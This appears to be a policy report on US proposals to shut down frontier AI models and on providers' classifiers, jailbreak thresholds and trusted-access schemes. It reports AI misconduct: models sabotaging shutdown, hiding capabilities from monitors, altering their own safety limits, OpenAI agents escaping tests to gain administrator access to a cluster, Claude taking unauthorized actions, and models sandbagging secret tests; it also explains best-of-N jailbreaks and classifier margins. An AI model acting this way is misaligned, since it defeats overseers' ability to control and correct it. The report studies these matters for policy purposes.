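### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Large AI companies have voluntarily agreed to show US authorities their new models before release, but the agreement does not require them to have a shutdown capability, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" for its June order. Lieu was uneasy about the order himself, and had joined three colleagues in asking the department for its legal authority and technical evaluations, according to Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

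The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill, applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such technology to others, for example through an API, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer it only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

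The revenue test could exempt new models. If it applies to each model separately, no model qualifies in the year it comes out, and Fable 5 would have been exempt in June. This problem doesn't arise if the test applies to all of a company's large models together. The Department of Homeland Security could settle which reading applies, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

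The department would act through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to require companies to be able to stop a model running, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut the system down. Companies would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
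- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

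None of these count if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.

Once a covered incident occurs, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and, where practicable, tell users how the order affects them. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to report to Congress on the incident and the order.

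A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The request would not pause the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill gives customers no appeal of their own. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Both would require notice and a chance for a hearing.

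The bill's text fits neither the June suspension nor the Hugging Face break-in well, although Lieu's office wrote that it addresses the problems behind both. In June, a person had got past a model's safeguards, which is not clearly any of the bill's four incidents. The June order was also preventive, whereas an emergency order under the bill can come only after an incident. The July break-ins began in tests, which the bill excludes, and OpenAI had never offered the main model to customers. A lawyer could argue that escaped agents are no longer in a "controlled environment", which is part of the bill's definition of red-teaming, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". Even if Congress passed the bill, officials might still use export law to respond to the next serious jailbreak.

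Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, and at the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the new Congress begins in January. He will chair the House Democratic caucus in that Congress, which should help him if he has to reintroduce the bill.

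### Objections to a shutdown power

A shutdown mechanism could attract attackers. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the bill with the Clipper chip, which the NSA developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while leaving the government a way to listen. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let outsiders exploit the same means of access. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect because the chip put private messages at risk, while a kill switch would affect whether a service is available.

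Hosted providers can also already shut off access to their models, as Anthropic demonstrated in June, and the bill would leave that control with the company. The extra risk is therefore smaller than the comparison suggests, but some remains because a company would have to keep its shutdown controls out of reach of intruders and the model itself. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. Large models also run across many machines, so switching off one machine would not stop them.

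A sudden shutdown can also take a tool away from people who defend computer systems. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the June order. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised it, said officials had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

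The bill partly addresses this. When CISA writes its rules, it would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier model. It would not have to act on either, and the section on emergency orders does not mention infrastructure. Some defenders can prepare on their own. Hugging Face investigated the July attack with its own open-source models (OpenAI, 2026), and no order to a hosting provider could have switched those off. A small hospital or water company is less likely to have the staff to do the same.

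Officials could also use the power against a company they dislike. Rozenshtein recounts that in June the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Sacks denied any link to the company's earlier disputes with the government, and the later request to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lends his denial some support.

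The threat of an order can influence companies even if officials never issue one, so the voluntary scheme for sharing new models before release is less voluntary than it looks. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with the scheme, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal", S&P Global reported.

The Kill Switch Act would make an arbitrary order harder to issue than it was in June, because the Secretary would have to identify an incident, consult two other officials and answer to Congress and a court. A hostile official could still exploit loose terms in the bill, such as "high-stakes context". The Secretary who issued the order would also decide the first appeal, which could take a week, and a company that defied the order for that week would risk fines of up to $140 million. The bill sets no expiry date for an order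 and no deadline for the court to rule, so a company could win its case after its customers had moved elsewhere.

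## The case for a legal process with published standards

Some critics of the June order accept that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. They want a law that sets in advance the grounds for blocking one, the evidence officials need, the deadlines and the appeal process. Anthropic called for such a law two days before the order took its models offline. Within a week of the order, Rozenshtein and four members of the House of Representatives also pressed for clear standards.

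### What its supporters want

Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, but he objects that officials issued it without standards, on disputed technical facts and amid clashing personalities. He argues that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must supply "meaningful standards and a defined process". He leaves open whether that should include licences for frontier models.

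The House members, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June. Their letter, Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), doesn't propose a law, but the questions indicate what they think a fair decision requires:

- The department should be able to explain its technical evaluations and say who carried them out.
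- It should test other models to the same standard, including open-weight ones, and say whether they have the same capability.
- It should tell the developer the facts behind its concern and give it a chance to fix the problem.
- It should have criteria and a timetable for restoring access, and the public should know who decides.
- If it means to control frontier models generally, it should do so through public rulemaking.

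BIS head Jeffrey Kessler partly addressed the first point when he testified in July. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that other parts of the Commerce Department assess models, and cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to S&P Global. Congress therefore learned roughly where the testing took place, but did not get all the information requested in the letter.

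Anthropic's more detailed proposal would require independent safety testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research (Quartz, 2026). The government could block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

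These supporters disagree about who should decide, and when. Anthropic wants a judge to rule before a model goes offline. Ted Lieu, who signed the House letter, later introduced the Kill Switch Act, under which a cabinet secretary would issue the order and a court would review it afterwards. Another signatory, Jay Obernolte, leads the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan. Their bill would also let the government stop a risky release, and it relies on outside auditors. The June draft would require the auditors to inspect developers twice a year and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to prosecutors, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

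### Executive Order 14409

The government already had a review process on paper in June, but it was voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A model that reaches the threshold on these tests is a "covered frontier model". Because the tests measure only cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

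The same agencies had to design a framework under which a developer may do three things, according to the wording reproduced in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It may also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

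The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may wait longer. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 September and gives the government the full 30 days. Its trusted partners, perhaps a power company and a bank, could start using the model on 1 October. A small business would have to wait until the developer released it to everyone, and the order sets no date for that.

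Trump rejected an earlier version of the order on 21 May. The Next Web reports that this draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, but Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes it as a voluntary reporting system. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the signed order as stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

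The order's clause on licensing prevents officials from using that section to create a licence requirement, but it doesn't remove powers they hold under other laws. Lutnick relied on export control law for the controls on Anthropic. Critics told Axios that these controls amounted to the licensing the order had just ruled out, but the clause is narrower than that. A developer can lawfully decline the review and still receive an "is informed" letter the day after its launch.

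Participation may also be less voluntary for some companies than for others. TechTarget doubts that developers who sell to federal agencies, or hope to, will feel free to refuse. Companies also have an incentive to join because, as Linklaters points out, participants help choose who gets early access. OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 when officials asked, although no rule required it to.

### A framework that few people have read

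On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not publish the framework, even though only the tests and thresholds are classified. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

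The White House then previewed the final version to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that there was still no public definition of a covered model and no established criteria for trusted partners.

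This secrecy makes the autumn's launches hard for outsiders to interpret. When a developer offers a new model to selected customers first, everyone else has to rely on the developer's explanation. The government may have asked for more time, or the company may have been cautious or short of computing power. Customers can plan around a 30-day review if they know it is under way, but at present they find out only if the developer or the government tells them.

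### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals the company had been advocating since June (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The 37-page text was unfinished, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026).

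The Commerce Department would be the regulator. A model would go offline in four steps:

1. An independent evaluator, registered with the department, examines the developer and its models every 180 days. The developer may pay the evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, it has 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department.
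3. The department petitions the federal district court in Washington to block the model.
4. If the judge agrees, the court can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. It must also involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, users and the public.

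On the public evidence, the government would probably have lost such a case in June. The results Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 fell far short of an imminent billion-dollar loss. The government's own tests may have shown something worse, but officials would have had to show that evidence to a judge.

The bill might not have prevented the June order. The draft bars any "department, agency, or officer" other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model, but the June letter came from Commerce and took the form of a licence requirement. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since written that the blocking power "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If he is right, officials who expected to lose in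 court could send another letter instead of using the blocking power. Users would then gain much less from the bill than its court test suggests, unless Congress also limited the use of export controls against hosted models.

The draft would also override state laws on AI risk disclosure, outside evaluation and serious incident reporting. States would keep their laws on matters such as child safety and civil rights, but their legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did not find this restriction in the FRONTIER Act.

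### Criticism from safety advocates

Advocates of stricter AI rules attacked Anthropic's draft within days. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act, which many of these advocates prefer, sets standards for auditors. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on fees that depend on an audit's result wouldn't prevent this, because a developer that dislikes a strict report could hire a different evaluator next time.

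Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected to the draft's court test, which requires a judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it online. The flaw seems real and easy to fix. A judge could still consider the danger when deciding whether the risk is imminent, but a law meant to prevent disasters should list both harms.

Both bills drew criticism for overriding state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft of the FRONTIER Act the best federal proposal so far but judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a timing problem with a proposed federal framework. Congress can cancel state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but the evaluation methods and certified assessors meant to replace them do not exist yet and will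 take years to develop. Anthropic's draft adds to this problem because it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and only Congress could tighten the rules.

Cimino accepted some of this. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic now wants to make clear that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut its models down. He also agreed that the bar for blocking must not be so high that the government can never use the power. But he defended the demanding court test as a protection against abuse, which is understandable because the government had shut Anthropic down without such a test.

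*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei renewed his call for federal rules around the start of December and got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In October, senators from both parties were negotiating a separate bill, but Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

### How the three processes compare

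The table uses Anthropic's draft as the example of statutory blocking, since it has the most detailed court test.

| | Emergency letter | Voluntary review | Statutory blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | BIS decides that a risk is unacceptable | A developer submits a model; classified tests decide whether it is covered | The Commerce Department petitions a court over an imminent risk of a listed kind |
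| Notice | Takes effect on receipt; in June, a few hours of phone calls came first | The developer knows from the start; customers may never be told | The petition comes before the suspension, so users may get some warning |
| Standard of proof | None published | A classified threshold, with no power to block | A judge must find a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 deaths or serious injuries |
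| Appeal | Lutnick's letter of 30 June provides for none if he reimposes the controls | No formal decision to appeal, even for a firm left off the partner list | A judge rules first; the losing side can normally go to a higher court |
| Predictability for users | Low: no known grounds and no end date | Moderate: launches may slip, but models already in use stay on | Higher: known grounds and an initial limit of 45 days |

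Statutory blocking does best for users on most rows, but not necessarily on the length of an outage. A first suspension of 45 days would be two and a half times as long as the June one, and the word "initial" implies that the court could extend it. A hospital that knew when the 45 days ended could at least decide whether to wait or move to another model, whereas under the emergency letter even Anthropic's staff were guessing how long the suspension would last.

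The ratings are also based on the assumption that each process operates alone, but the first two currently operate together. A model can go through the voluntary review, launch on time and then become unavailable because of a letter, much as Fable 5 did after government testing. Protecting users from this would require a rule that limits what officials can do after a model has passed.

### Large firms, known tests and slow courts

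Critics of government review worry that it protects dominant companies, and the framework gives them some grounds for this. Three of the largest developers saw a draft, while most small ones could not find out what the government would look for. If a start-up doesn't know the threshold, neither it nor its investors can tell whether to budget for a month's delay.

Publishing the standards would remove most of that advantage. Compliance would still cost money, and an evaluation every 180 days takes a larger share of a small company's budget than of Google's. Anthropic's June proposal dealt with this by exempting companies below its revenue and spending limits, but a small company with a very capable model would then escape testing. The choice of trusted partners also favours large firms, because developers and officials will tend to pick organisations they already know. The Federation of American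 Scientists proposes public criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a small water company could apply on the same terms as a large bank.

A second worry is that a developer who knows the exact test questions can train a model to do badly on them while leaving the dangerous skill intact. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but a weak reason to hide the rest of the standard. Exam boards publish a syllabus and a pass mark without publishing next year's paper. The government could similarly publish which skills it tests for, such as breaking into a simulated company network without human help, and how often a model must succeed to be covered.

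Someone still needs to check the secret questions. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists suggests giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would add time and expense to each review, but it would avoid the competition for lenient audits that Bullock fears.

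The objection that courts are too slow is harder to answer. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says the government has to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He also thinks the June order did lasting damage to trust in American technology, and he would prefer a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court.

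Courts can act faster than this objection assumes. Cimino compared Anthropic's proposal with the law on urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that under that law the government can get a temporary restraining order without notifying the other side, which is close to what he wants for AI. In a more ordinary example, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the president told agencies to stop using the company's models in February, and a judge granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The case was still going on in June, so a court may grant temporary relief within weeks but take much longer to reach a final decision.

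A few weeks is too long to wait if an attack is under way, but a restraining order takes far less time. In June, about a day passed between Amazon's warning to officials and Lutnick's letter, probably long enough to put the evidence before a judge.

Congress could let a judge suspend a model within hours on limited evidence, and require the government to prove its case soon afterwards. Under federal court rules, a restraining order issued without notice to the other side expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or that side agrees to an extension. Such an order might have taken Fable 5 offline as quickly as Lutnick's letter did, but users would have known the date by which the government had to justify the suspension.

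## The case for letting providers decide who gets which capabilities

An emergency order or a court injunction can take a model offline for everyone. AI companies argue that they can usually avoid this by blocking a model's dangerous uses and leaving the rest available. The provider gives the public a version with filters on cybersecurity and biology, then lifts some of those filters for users it has vetted.

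A shutdown mostly affects people who were never going to use the model's dangerous capabilities. The safeguards were not triggered in more than 19 out of 20 sessions with Fable 5, yet the June order stopped those sessions too. Filters also let a company release a model earlier. Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5 sent most biology questions to an older model, but Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months.

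Providers are also well placed to find holes in their own filters. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, reports that OpenAI also thinks access to cyber tools should depend on who is using them.

### Checks on the customer

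Providers restrict access by country before anyone sends a request. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its rule to cover ownership as well as location. According to *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it refuses companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it doesn't sell, such as China. It therefore bars a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary, even though it sells to other Singapore companies. Applying such a rule to a whole company is much easier than checking the nationality of every employee, which the June order required.

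For its less restricted models, Anthropic also judges the applicant's surroundings. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, a trusted-access scheme for security work, lists the local legal environment and the risks that someone will divert the capability elsewhere or compel the customer to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An applicant can't know in advance how Anthropic will judge its country's laws, whereas it can look up whether it meets a 50% ownership rule.

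Identity checks tie an account to a real person or company, so a banned user can't easily open another one. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic requires a physical government ID and a live selfie for selected features.

Verified accounts are also worth stealing, so OpenAI requires individual members of its cybersecurity scheme to sign in with a physical security key, a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Existing members had until 1 October to comply.

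When providers vet applicants, they check both their identity and whether they do the work they describe. A valid passport doesn't show that someone has a legitimate reason to break into computer systems, so providers also ask for evidence such as professional certificates, past reports or a public record of flaws found.

### Checks on the request

Once a customer has access, the model's training is the first check on what they ask. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse to give prohibited cyber help even when users disguise their intent. But a provider can't easily correct this training when somebody finds a way round it, because it is part of the model. A safety classifier is a separate system that the provider can replace without changing the main model. Anthropic replaced one in June in less than three weeks.

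The provider has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. For example, a classifier might score requests from 0, clearly safe, to 100, clearly an attack, with nearly all real attacks scoring above 60. If the provider blocks everything above 60, it misses the occasional attack that scores 55. If it lowers the threshold to 40, it catches that attack but also blocks the harmless requests that score between 40 and 60, which make up Anthropic's safety margin.

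The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak's wording lowers any request's risk score by 15 points. An attack that should score 70 then scores 55, so a threshold of 60 lets it through but a threshold of 40 still blocks it. At the lower threshold, the jailbreak works only for requests that should score below 55, and few of those are dangerous. Anthropic calls such a bypass minor.

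For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It knew this would frustrate users, but did it so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. The right size depends on how much harm the provider expects from a missed attack and how much it minds annoying honest customers, so a company with different priorities could reasonably choose a different margin.

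In June Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easily other people could find them. An agreed scale would have given Anthropic and the government a more definite basis for their argument that month.

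A provider can also reduce wrongful blocks by changing what it forbids, without moving the threshold. Fable 5.1, released at the start of September, is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic gives this as one reason its newer cyber safeguards block far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in a similar way, by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail.

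OpenAI adds a second check in higher-risk cases. Its classifiers check an answer while the model is writing it. If one of them flags the answer, the system can pause it while a larger model reviews the whole conversation and either releases or withholds the answer. This lets OpenAI use a sensitive first classifier without refusing every answer it flags, although some honest users have to wait longer.

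When Anthropic's classifiers block Fable 5, a weaker fallback model answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic also used the fallback for suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. A fallback is usually better for the user than a refusal, but it can still spoil work that depends on consistency. IntuitionLabs (2026) advises scientists to record which model answered each request and to repeat important analyses. Using a fallback is only safe if the weaker model can't do much harm with the same request.

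### Data retention and account bans

Some misuse can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of one request until one works. Each attempt may look like an odd but harmless question. Spying and extortion campaigns can also be spread across many conversations. Anthropic therefore keeps all prompts and answers from Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, so that automated systems can examine them together.

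By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each viewing. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it.

The rule mattered to businesses with zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. A bank or law firm, for example, might have promised its clients that no outside company would store their information. Such a customer could turn on retention in a separate workspace and use it only for less sensitive work, or stay with older models. The rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

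Many regulated firms could not use the new models at all, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned business buyers that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become closely related.

Anthropic responded in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software still looks for misuse, but it sends its alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. OpenAI had introduced a similar option in August, The Stack reported.

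The customer now has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. This also changes what the monitoring can catch. A bank will want to know that someone has stolen an employee's password, but a company that is misusing the model won't act on an alert about its own behaviour, although the real-time classifiers still apply to it.

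At the start of December the system was still not generally available. Until it is, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* warns that the company may change or withdraw this exception. A hospital that builds a service on it could therefore lose access to the model even if neither the model nor the law changes.

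An account ban is the last layer and depends on the others, because a provider needs retained data to spot a pattern of misuse and identity checks to keep a banned user from returning. OpenAI reviews an account's related conversations before it acts, which helps it tell a persistent attacker from a security professional whose individual requests look much the same.

### The trusted-access schemes in late 2026

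Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security users apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since 6 October. Anthropic moved existing members of Project Glasswing into the highest tier.

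OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI decides for each model how many refusals a tier removes.

| Scheme | Who can join | What it unlocks | How members can lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies |
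| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | As above; exceeding the user limit suspends access for the whole organisation |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure | As for Red Team Access |
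| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Individuals lose it if their plan or sign-in security no longer qualifies |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | OpenAI forbids resale, use by customers and unauthorised testing |

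Anthropic's scheme gives independent researchers more access than OpenAI's. Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, although safeguards still block offensive work. A researcher with Daybreak Blue can select GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, but gets the same refusals as everyone else. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red.

Both companies still block some uses after approval. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, the mass destruction of data, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it fails. Approval for security work also does not remove the biology filters.

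Biology access is harder to get. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program removes some biology safeguards for vetted researchers. It was invite-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs, and by late November researchers could apply. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* takes only selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and it considers their biosafety and security controls. A biologist without an institution therefore has no obvious way into OpenAI's programme, whereas a freelance security researcher can get some help from both companies.

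### One request through every layer

Suppose a five-person security firm in Leeds is checking a client's booking software. A tester suspects a flaw in the login page and wants Mythos 5.2 to write an exploit that proves the flaw exists. The December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets most of the steps.

1. Country and ownership. The firm is British and its founders own it, so it passes. It would fail if a Chinese company bought 51% of it, and it might fail if most of its clients were police forces.
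2. Identity. The director supplies the firm's legal name, address and registration number, as well as personal identification. Approval covers only the account that applied. If the director applies from the firm's Claude account, the separate account its programs use for the API gets nothing.
3. Vetting. Writing exploits requires Red Team Access. A small firm without a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. A firm with one certified tester fails here, however good that tester is.
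4. Client work. Approval covers only the firm's own systems, so it must apply again to offer testing as a service. Its staff must operate the model and review whatever the client receives. If the client wants to question the model directly, the answer is no, because Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for that kind of product.
5. Data retention. Anthropic stores the client's code for 30 days. The exemption for zero-retention customers covers internal use, which this isn't, so a client that forbids outside storage probably ends the matter.
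6. Setup. An administrator must assign the right people to a workspace with the access switched on. If the firm buys its models through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, it can't join without a retention exemption.
7. The model and its classifiers. The tester finally sends the request. The model may still refuse it or a classifier may block it, and Anthropic warns that this sometimes happens to permitted work. If the client ran a power grid, the request could require Specialized Access.
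8. The fallback. A firm that gave up at an earlier step could use the public Fable model. It might find the flaw, but when the tester asks for an exploit, the request is likely to go to a weaker model.
9. Monitoring. A good break-in test looks like a break-in. Automated systems may flag the conversation for a person to read, and if that person thinks the firm has broken the rules, Anthropic can withdraw its access.

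Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access in two weeks and on a service about a week later, so the firm should allow at least three weeks before the tester's first request. In early December, reviews were taking longer because of high demand. The firm doesn't have to repeat the reviews for every client, so an established business can tolerate the delay, but it is a serious problem for one that has just won its first contract.

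Small error rates also add up over so many steps. If seven checks each independently stopped 5% of honest applicants, together they would stop about 30%. The true figure is probably lower, because an organisation with good paperwork tends to pass several checks at once, but this also concentrates the failures among small and new firms.

At OpenAI, the tester would need Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI allows members to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, so the job seems to be allowed, but the firm can't let its client use Daybreak. The tester also has to switch it on, because it stays off by default after approval.

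### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

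A provider relies on filters to sell a dangerous model to the public, so if they fall behind, it has to hold the model back or accept more risk. Anthropic chose to hold back. It had already slowed some work over the summer, when it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These decisions suggest that a company will not always put the next sale first.

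But the pause is a much smaller sacrifice than a recall, because customers keep access to Fable 5.2 and Anthropic still earns income from it. The announcement concerns general release, so vetted users may also be able to get a new model before the public does.

Anthropic's own staff can be even further ahead. In August they were heavily using a stronger model that the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Amodei did announce one limit on internal use. On a trial basis, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

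The pause has no fixed end, so a business that was counting on the next model can't tell whether the filters need a month of work or a year. If Anthropic alone judges when the filters are good enough, nobody outside the company can tell the business either.

### The objection that providers are unaccountable gatekeepers

Providers' decisions about access also affect which security firms succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that a security firm's advantage, which used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, now also comes from access to models. If Anthropic accepts one testing firm and rejects its rival, the rival may lose clients for a reason largely unrelated to its skill.

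A rejected applicant has few remedies. Anthropic says it may withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A firm that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, but the new application also goes to Anthropic. When an individual fails OpenAI's verification, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or explain the checks behind it.

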